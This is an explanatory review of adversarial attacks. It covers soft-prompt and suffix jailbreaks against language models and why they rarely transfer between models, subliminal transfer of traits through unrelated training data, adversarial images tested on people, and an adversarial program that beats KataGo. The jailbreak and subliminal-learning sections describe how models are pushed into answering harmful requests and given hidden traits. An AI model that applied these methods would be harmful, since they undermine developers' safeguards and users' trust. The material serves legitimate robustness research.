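Several language models with seven or eight billion parameters use representations of 4,096 numbers. At that size, the expected effect on the second network is about 1.2 per cent of the effect on the first, and the chance that it reaches 10 per cent is below 3 in a billion. These figures are for the size of the effect, regardless of its direction. Half the time, $R$ is negative and the attack pushes the second network's score in the opposite direction to the one the attacker wants.

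Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't compute identical functions. The proof shows that two systems can agree on every possible input and still share no internal direction that an attacker could exploit. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real networks resemble this case.

### Tests on ten classifiers and eight language models

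The researchers trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and data, changing only the random seed. From 20 pictures of one class, they computed a single change to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. A change to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the networks used to compute it, or slightly less well. A change to an internal layer worked on the networks used to compute it but seldom on the others. Making the internal change larger didn't help it transfer, and neither did computing it against up to seven networks at once.

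Some attacks on the first layer did transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. The pixel changes were large. The smallest limit was 0.25, a quarter of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so some patterns may have contained visible features of the target class. That would make the success of the pixel attacks less surprising, but it wouldn't explain why the internal attacks failed.

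For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a series of vectors that the attacker inserts where the representations of words would normally go. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group had representations of the same length, so a soft prompt built on one would fit the others. Soft prompts built on one model rarely made another more likely to answer harmful requests.

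This experiment is less conclusive than the one on classifiers. The soft prompts varied greatly in strength from one attempt to the next, and a weak attack on the source model is a poor test of transfer. The researchers also compared their results with those Zou and colleagues got from text suffixes on other models, rather than building suffixes for the same eight models. Meade and colleagues had found no consistent transfer of such suffixes among open models, so an attack on the input may or may not transfer.

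Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on these related models as on the one they were built for. So general fragility probably doesn't explain why soft prompts fail to transfer between unrelated models.

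### Similar neighbours, unrelated coordinates

This may seem to conflict with the finding by Angell and colleagues that text jailbreaks transfer reliably between models with similar representations. But their measure, the overlap between each sentence's nearest neighbours in two models, ignores rotation. If a model represents two sentences as $a$ and $b$, and a second model rotates both, then

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a\cdot b.$$

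Rotation preserves all lengths and distances, so every sentence keeps the same neighbours, but the angle between $a$ and its rotated version $Qa$ can be close to 90 degrees.

Each model converts a text attack into vectors in its own coordinate system. If two models place similar sentences together, the attack can end up near the same sentences in both, even though the vectors differ. A soft prompt skips this conversion, so the second model receives vectors that are meaningful only in the first model's coordinates. Neighbour overlap is therefore relevant to attacks on text, but attacks on representations transfer only if the coordinates themselves line up.

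Gupta and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity on 100 passages of text. The average cosine between two models' representations of the same passage was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned relatives and below 0.05 for independently developed models. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like neighbour overlap, compares how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another. CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models, so some pairs had almost the same arrangement by this measure but unrelated coordinates.

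The high CKA scores are weak evidence on their own, because with only 100 passages and 4,096 dimensions, two sets of random vectors would score about 0.98 on the formula the researchers give. By the stricter neighbour measure, most of Angell and colleagues' models were some way from being rotated copies of one another. The low cosines are the firmer result, and the explanation depends on them.

### Why pictures might behave like internal attacks

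If two vision-language models compute the same function, the proof implies that an altered picture should affect them equally, because a picture is an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that the language model inside such a system normally takes text as input, and that a picture works more like a direct change to its internal state. The projector converts the picture into vectors that may not correspond to any text. Because each developer trains a projector separately, the same picture can produce quite different vectors in two systems.

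Their measurements support this. Just after the projector, no two models they compared had similar representations of the same pictures. By the last layer, the representations were similar again in models built on the same language model. When the researchers bypassed the projector and computed the attack on the vectors entering the language model, the attack transferred. The account also fits the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found between models whose projectors had started from identical weights, and the failure on the model whose projector had gone through a separate stage of training.

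Text attacks on vision-language models transferred more readily. Gupta and colleagues built suffixes against two of 16 such models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It tended to be higher when the source and target models used the same language model, so some of this transfer is between related systems. The choice of image encoder made little difference.

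The explanation is less certain for Chameleon, which has no separately trained projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its versions also represent pictures too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not test this. Attacks on pictures do sometimes transfer between vision-language models. Huang and colleagues built universal patterns against CLIP encoders, and these made several chat systems misdescribe a photograph. Disrupting a description may require less precision than making a model comply with a harmful request, since almost any large error in the representation will spoil a description.

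### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and co-authors described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even when that output has no apparent connection with the trait. The training changes the student itself, so this isn't an adversarial attack on a finished system, but it raises the same question of whether a signal that affects one model will affect another.

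In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy, the student, on the numbers. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* (2026), an account of the study by the Spanish news agency EFE, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite animal did so 12 per cent of the time. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

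The effect doesn't require language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with two digit classifiers, a teacher and a student, that start from the same weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability without seeing a digit or a label in training.

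A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step, of rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

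$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input. If the student started from different weights, the difference between the outputs would no longer be $J\Delta$, and the calculation would not apply.

For language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to one internal direction. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's representations by a roughly constant vector, and training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. The student still acquired the trait when the researchers added the vector to the teacher instead of giving it the instruction.

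They also tested whether a trait's vector in one model helped predict numbers written by another model with the same trait. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Both models may have a direction for loving cats, but its side effects on the numbers they write seem specific to each model. This is close to Gupta and colleagues' explanation of why soft prompts don't transfer.

### Later evidence of weak transfer between different models

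More recent results show that a common starting point isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, varying what teacher and student had in common. They measured the share of students trained on a biased teacher's numbers that favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely push this share above about 6 per cent. The last column gives the median gain in the probability of naming the animal among only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect.

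| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
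| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest within a single model, but it never vanished between models. Shared starting weights increased transfer in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. As with image classifiers, transfer could be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had started from the same ones, so systems can be less independent than their developers believe. The team had to retrain two models to make the comparison.

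The weaker transfer may have occurred because part of the signal was quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only how often each number appeared. When teacher and student were the same model, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A signal carried by frequencies might depend less on a model's internal arrangement, though the researchers did not establish that this explained the transfer between models.

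They found that transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But much of that transfer was not very subliminal, because those probabilities include the ones for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In one test that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers excluded animal names.

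Researchers also disagree about how robust the original effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually faded when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, but in a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters. Dubiński and colleagues have shown that a model can pass on more than simple preferences to another model with the same base. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

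## Images built to mislead machines, shown to people

Nobody can insert vectors into a brain, so an attack computed on a network can reach people only as something they see, hear or read. People may still be vulnerable, because Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that two systems with unrelated internal coordinates can fail on the same altered pictures if they respond to pictures in similar enough ways. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether people and image classifiers respond to pictures similarly enough for this to happen.

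People are hard to test this way because they nearly always recognise a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a dog. To detect any weaker influence, researchers have had to make the picture hard to see, or ask a question that people can't answer just by recognising the dog.

### Pictures flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short any further processing. People pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or a cabbage. A glimpse this short causes some mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect of the alterations can show up. It also limits the brain's use of feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the networks in the study lacked.

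The researchers built each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because Liu and colleagues had found that this helps attacks transfer. They also added a layer to the networks that blurs a picture more towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, and kept only the perturbations that misled all ten. Pixel values could change by up to 32 on a 0 to 255 scale, about three times the limit for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal patterns, and people could see the noise.

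Visible noise might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to build the attacks, the upright perturbations worked on 57 to 89 per cent of pictures and the inverted ones on at most 1.5 per cent.

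People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment again alongside new ones, and gives an average increase in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one person working on one pair of categories.

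An upright perturbation could still cause more errors than an inverted one by covering the parts of the picture that matter, such as a dog's muzzle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they might push a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the noise only hid things, people would have no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other, but they chose the targeted one more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. It was statistically detectable when people answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly.

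With more time, people generally recognised the original object. The researchers offered two explanations. Feedback within the visual system may make people more robust, in which case networks with similar feedback might be more robust too. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to attacks that can't be found using networks without feedback. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for whether extra time to think protects people.

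Extra time may not have removed the effect entirely. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with about 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5 per cent with the upright perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the inverted one. They took this as a sign that some of the original effect might have come from the noise covering useful details.

### Guessing the machine's answer

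Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out how a machine had labelled an image. None of the images had been designed with human vision in mind. The main set contained 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had labelled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People saw a pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other patterns, and chose the one they thought was AlexNet's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

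Seven further experiments used harder choices and other kinds of image, including patterns like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone reported that in each experiment, between 81 and 98 per cent of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

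That way of counting makes the agreement look much stronger than it was, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* In the version with all 48 labels on display, someone guessing at random would match the machine on an average of one pattern out of 48. People who matched it on two were counted as agreeing with it, even though they had disagreed on the other 46. Half of those who matched it exactly once were also counted as agreeing. By this measure, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label.

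| Images and choices | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 62 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 10 | 2 |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "what is this?" | 10 | 2 |
| Static-like patterns, eight choices | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 16 | 11 |
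| Photographs with noise in one corner, two choices | 73 | 50 |
| Solid objects with misleading textures, two choices | 60 | 50 |

Every figure is above chance, but when people chose among 48 labels, they disagreed with the machine nine times out of ten. None of the 335 people who did that task agreed with it on half or more of the patterns. The agreement was also concentrated in a few patterns. AlexNet called one pattern a chain-link fence, and it does look like one. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance in the first version of the task.

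Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour and curvature, so they tested people with alternative labels that also fit those features. AlexNet had labelled an orange curve as a volcano, for example, so they offered "volcano" together with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a glowing orange shape. With four such labels for each of ten patterns, people chose the machine's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A separate group who saw the same patterns with randomly chosen alternatives agreed with the machine 49.8 per cent of the time.

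The researchers had picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5 per cent, like 49.8 per cent, is not a neutral estimate of agreement. But the network chose from all of these labels and hundreds of others, and was still more than 99 per cent confident in its answer. The people evidently either couldn't detect whatever determined the network's answer or weren't swayed by it.

In another test, Dujmović and colleagues kept the same categories but used different patterns that the same method had produced for each label. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the patterns that most resembled the category and below chance for those that least resembled it. So even within a single category, people tended to choose the network's label only for some images. They also found that agreement fell to chance overall for images generated by some other methods.

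Even people who agree with the machine may not believe that they are looking at a bagel, so none of this shows that people are fooled. As Zhou and Firestone pointed out, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. People can report either fact, but a classifier must pick a label from its list, and its output cannot indicate that a picture merely resembles a bagel. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, and suggested that the reason might be the limits of the eyes instead of how people classify objects. A network receives exact pixel values, but a person sees them through a screen and an eye that lose the finest differences.

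### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Both versions obviously showed the same thing, so recognising it gave people no reason to prefer either. If they still favoured the version that a network rated as more cat-like, the perturbation must have influenced them.

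They tried three designs, which they numbered as experiments 2 to 4.

- In experiment 2, with 389 people, both versions came from a photograph of the class in question. One perturbation made networks more confident that a cat was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
- In experiment 3, with 396 people, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom.
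- In experiment 4, with 389 people, the photograph again showed something else, perhaps an omelette. One version pushed networks towards one class, such as "cat", and the other pushed them towards a different class, such as "truck". In some blocks of trials the question was which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

The researchers built the perturbations against six ImageNet networks, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16. People could look at the images for as long as they liked. Each person made 104 choices, including eight with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got too many of those eight wrong.

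Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured 53 to 55 per cent of the time in experiment 2 and 55 to 57 per cent of the time in the other two experiments, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every class the researchers tested. It was detectable even at a limit of 2, which is a fifth of the limit for the universal patterns and less than a tenth of the limit in the flashed-picture experiment.

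Each experiment has a weakness that another addresses. Making a cat more cat-like might just sharpen the picture, which would explain the result of experiment 2 but not the others. In experiment 3, the mirrored perturbation was less noticeable than the original, so people might have picked whichever version looked more distorted, though a further test indicated that they hadn't. Experiment 4 rules this out more directly, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is strange, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

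The effect on people was tiny compared with the effect on machines. In experiment 4, with the smallest perturbations, people chose in the predicted direction on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to build the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent.

A simple model makes the gap easier to interpret. Suppose that the perturbation decides the choice on a share $p$ of trials, and that the rest are coin tosses. The predicted choice then occurs with probability

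$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

For people, 52 per cent gives $p = 0.04$, so the perturbation determined roughly one choice in 25. For the network, 85.3 per cent gives $p = 0.71$, or roughly seven choices in ten.

Inattention can't account for much of this. If attentive people were as sensitive as the network, they would have had to ignore the pictures on about 94 per cent of trials to bring the figure down to 52 per cent, and the checks would have caught most of them. Veerabadran and colleagues call inattention a minor factor and think people are less sensitive mainly because they differ from these networks. People learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, represent scenes as solid objects in space, and have feedback connections throughout the visual system. Other researchers have found that adding such features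 to networks makes them more robust, although nobody has shown how much each contributes in people.

A bias also isn't necessarily an error, because neither version of an omelette is a cat and so there is no right answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single altered picture and asked what it was, they made relatively few mistakes, even with a limit of 16. So the perturbations influenced how people compared two pictures but usually didn't change what they thought either picture showed.

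### Shared statistics or shared architecture?

Neuroscience partly inspired the design of convolutional networks, which loosely resemble the visual system. If that resemblance explains the shared bias, the results have little bearing on minds built differently.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested this using transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other from the start. The design is not based on the eye or brain. They compared transformers with convolutional networks trained on the same data and about equally accurate, at 86.6 and 86.3 per cent on ImageNet. In a repeat of experiment 4, perturbations from both kinds of network biased people in the predicted direction, at rates of 52.5 per cent for transformers and 51.5 per cent for convolutional networks. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

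They concluded that a resemblance between the networks' layout and the brain's can't be the main cause. They suggested instead that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that are too complex to describe by average brightness or contrast. This is close to Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, but adds that people also respond slightly to such features.

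The experiment is better evidence against the architecture explanation than for the data explanation. The bias survived when the network's design changed and the data stayed the same. A direct test of the data explanation would keep the design fixed and vary the data, for example by training one design on ordinary photographs and on images with quite different statistics, to see whether only the photographs led to perturbations that influence people. Both kinds of network were also trained to name objects, which people do too, so the shared task could be the cause.

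Architecture did make a difference in a direct comparison. The researchers showed 396 people a transformer's version and a convolutional network's version of the same photograph, both pushed towards the same class, and asked which looked more like that class. People chose the transformer's version on about 61 or 62 per cent of trials. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines in the photograph, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. The correlation was only 0.16, so edges are at most part of the reason. When the researchers put shape and texture in conflict, the transformers also relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional networks did. A system's design can evidently affect how closely the patterns it learns from data match those that people use.

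### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Images built to mislead adversarially trained networks may be more likely to mislead people than images built to mislead ordinary networks. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a tiny change can reverse, so an attacker has to alter something more substantial, which people might also rely on.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects with such networks. They altered animal photographs using several versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. They then showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern before or after it, and asked people to choose from nine categories, including dog, bird, frog and crab. The study had 119 participants.

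The researchers limited the Euclidean norm of each perturbation to 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise of that size doesn't prevent people from recognising objects, and perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Moving the photograph the same distance towards a real picture of the new category had no effect on people's answers, so the network was doing more than blending in such a picture.

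The ordinary network's failure here doesn't conflict with the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, because a perturbation that determines one in 25 choices between nearly identical pictures would rarely make anyone call a dog a frog.

Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as small, and by one measure they are, because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a norm of about 130. In more familiar units they look larger. Each picture has 150,528 pixel values, so a norm of 30 is a typical change of

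$$255 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 20$$

on the scale of 0 to 255, about ten times the smallest limit in the paired experiments. The Euclidean norm also allows the attacker to leave most of the picture alone and concentrate on a few places. If only a tenth of the pixel values change, they can change by about 62 each, which is enough to draw a beak.

### Had the dog become a bird?

If the altered picture actually shows a bird, people who answer "bird" are not mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues could dismiss this worry for their pictures because people with plenty of time still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues can't dismiss it this way, because their effect was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 milliseconds or 800. They counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's label as an error, which assumes that a change of this size can't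 alter what a picture shows.

Another of their results makes that assumption doubtful. When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended animal 70 per cent of the time, even though some of the pictures weren't convincing. Noise contains no animal for people to mistake for another, so the procedure must have been drawing one. It plausibly draws animals into photographs too, perhaps by reusing the lines and colours already there. The researchers remark on how inventively the perturbations combined features of two animals in a single picture.

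Still, the altered photograph may not simply be a good picture of a bird. People had only nine answers to choose from, so someone who saw a dog with a beak had to pick one of them. As with Zhou and Firestone's cloud, the picture might have looked like a bird without looking as if it were one. It would help to give people unlimited time and let them answer "an altered photograph of a dog." If most of them still saw only a bird, the category would have changed by the only standard available, but if they could identify the dog after a careful look, the shorter viewing had misled them.

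On either reading, the network had learned something about human vision, since a perturbation of 30 in a random direction has no effect on people, while these changed most of their answers. Disrupting people as often as a second network of the same kind took a perturbation about twice as large. That gap is much smaller than for ordinary networks, which might suggest that adversarially trained networks categorize images roughly as people do.

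### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by looking for pictures on which adversarially trained networks disagree. If two networks confidently give different answers, at most one can match what people see.

They used four such networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which make six pairs. For each pair, they searched for pictures that one network would call, say, a lion and the other a race car. They searched among the outputs of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels, so the results contain recognisable objects or at least object-like shapes, and aren't small alterations of photographs. The search covered every ordered pair of eight categories, 56 in all, and they kept three pictures for each combination:

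$$6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008.$$

Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 168 pictures each, with no time limit, and each picture was judged by ten people. Each network predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, about chance, on the pictures built to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted each person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or on answers that people marked as certain.

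Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so whenever one matches a person the other doesn't, and the average over all four networks has to be 50 per cent. The experiment could still have found that one network did much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation, that network agreed with them about 86 per cent of the time. None of the four networks came close to that with real people, so none of their boundaries between these categories match people's.

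Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which had no part in producing the pictures, give a fairer measure of overall agreement. On average, they matched individual people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The four original networks also did better, at between 65 and 72 per cent, on pictures that the researchers had built using the other three. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the network under attack, like the accidental flaws in Nakkiran's experiment, but even networks that nobody had targeted agreed with people about 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other.

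Two networks from the group of 17 agreed only 67.2 per cent of the time. On these pictures, a robust network agrees with a person about as often as with another robust network, while people agree with one another noticeably more often. People seem to share a way of sorting these pictures that each network captures only partly and in its own way. The most robust networks captured it no better than the rest.

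These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A network can predict a few changes that matter to people even if many of its category boundaries differ from theirs. Adversarial training only requires a network to give stable answers for images close to ordinary photographs, and the generated pictures can be far from any photograph. The training also differed, because Gaziv and colleagues measured perturbations by the Euclidean norm, whereas Reznik and colleagues' networks had learned to resist changes limited by the maximum norm. Gaziv and colleagues had noticed that networks trained with the maximum norm were much less effective at steering people towards a chosen category.

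### What counts as an adversarial example for a person?

By a strict standard, a picture would have to fool a person as the altered panda fooled GoogLeNet. The change would have to be slight enough to pass for harmless noise. The viewer would have unlimited time and would have to give an outright wrong answer, such as "gibbon", rather than lean slightly towards it in a comparison. The answer would also have to be wrong by some measure other than the viewer's own opinion.

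None of these experiments produced such a picture. Elsayed and colleagues caused errors, but only with visible noise and a 63-millisecond glimpse. Veerabadran and colleagues met the conditions on size and time, but people still knew what the pictures showed. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers outright, but they altered the pictures more, which may have changed the right answer too. Reznik and colleagues' pictures had no original label, and people's answers were the only standard of correctness, so the majority could not be wrong.

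The flashed pictures meet a weaker standard because they made people and networks err in the same direction, judged by what the unaltered photograph showed. That makes them a shared exploit when people have little time to look.

One difficulty, as Elsayed and colleagues observed, is that fooling people who have unlimited time would require a better standard than human labels. Judgements of length or brightness might be more suitable than judgements about cats, because researchers can check them with a ruler or a light meter. They could look for a faint pattern that makes people misjudge the lengths of two lines, then measure the lines to confirm whether they had really changed.

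The other difficulty is that all of these attacks were designed using networks that imperfectly resemble human vision. The closest thing to a direct attack that Veerabadran and colleagues describe is a 2020 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to imitate the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, but the alterations were not subtle. Reznik and colleagues mention neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each brain may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which would stay hidden because researchers have no practical way to target one person's vision.

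So the lack of a clear human example is only weak evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence that people have the particular weaknesses of ordinary classifiers to a much lesser degree. Like the people, the 85.3 per cent network was tested on pictures made to fool other networks, and the same pictures swayed seven in ten of its choices but only one in 25 of theirs.

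## A blind spot shared by superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, the final score determines what counts as an error, whereas experiments on pictures depend on human labels. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, so they are a good test of whether great skill protects a system from attack.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

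### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then uses the network to guide a search:

1. From the current position, follow a promising line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet.
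2. Have the network evaluate that position.
3. Update the average evaluation of every move along the line.
4. Repeat many times, then play the move that the search favours.

Each repetition is called a visit. With a single visit there is no real search, and KataGo plays on the network's first impression.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its training rewarded the network for predicting the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. A better network made the search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, used the same method, as do most other strong Go programs.

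Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength in Elo ratings. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

KataGo's estimated rating is about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 visits. The best human player was rated 3,845, so KataGo with 512 visits should beat that player about 98 per cent of the time. The estimated threshold for superhuman play is around 128 visits.

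This estimate comes from a chain of comparisons between programs, not from games against the champion. The chain starts with a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The attack on KataGo is a counterexample, and the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) disputes the label "superhuman" because strong human players can now beat these programs. The label is still accurate if it only describes how KataGo does against people who play normally.

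### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started to win.

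The first adversary exploited a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass before securing its territory under the strict scoring rules used for computer play. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

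They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The table gives this adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72 |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be ten points too high or too low. But KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

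Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. The adversary remained a weak Go player. *Human games* records Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beating it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up with a novice's ranking.

The adversary regularly defeated KataGo, which no professional could beat, yet beginners can beat the adversary. It was at some disadvantage against people because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, since their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

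### The loop of stones

The adversary wins by capturing a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. It first places a small group of its own stones where KataGo will surround them, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and fills its remaining liberties until it can capture the whole ring.

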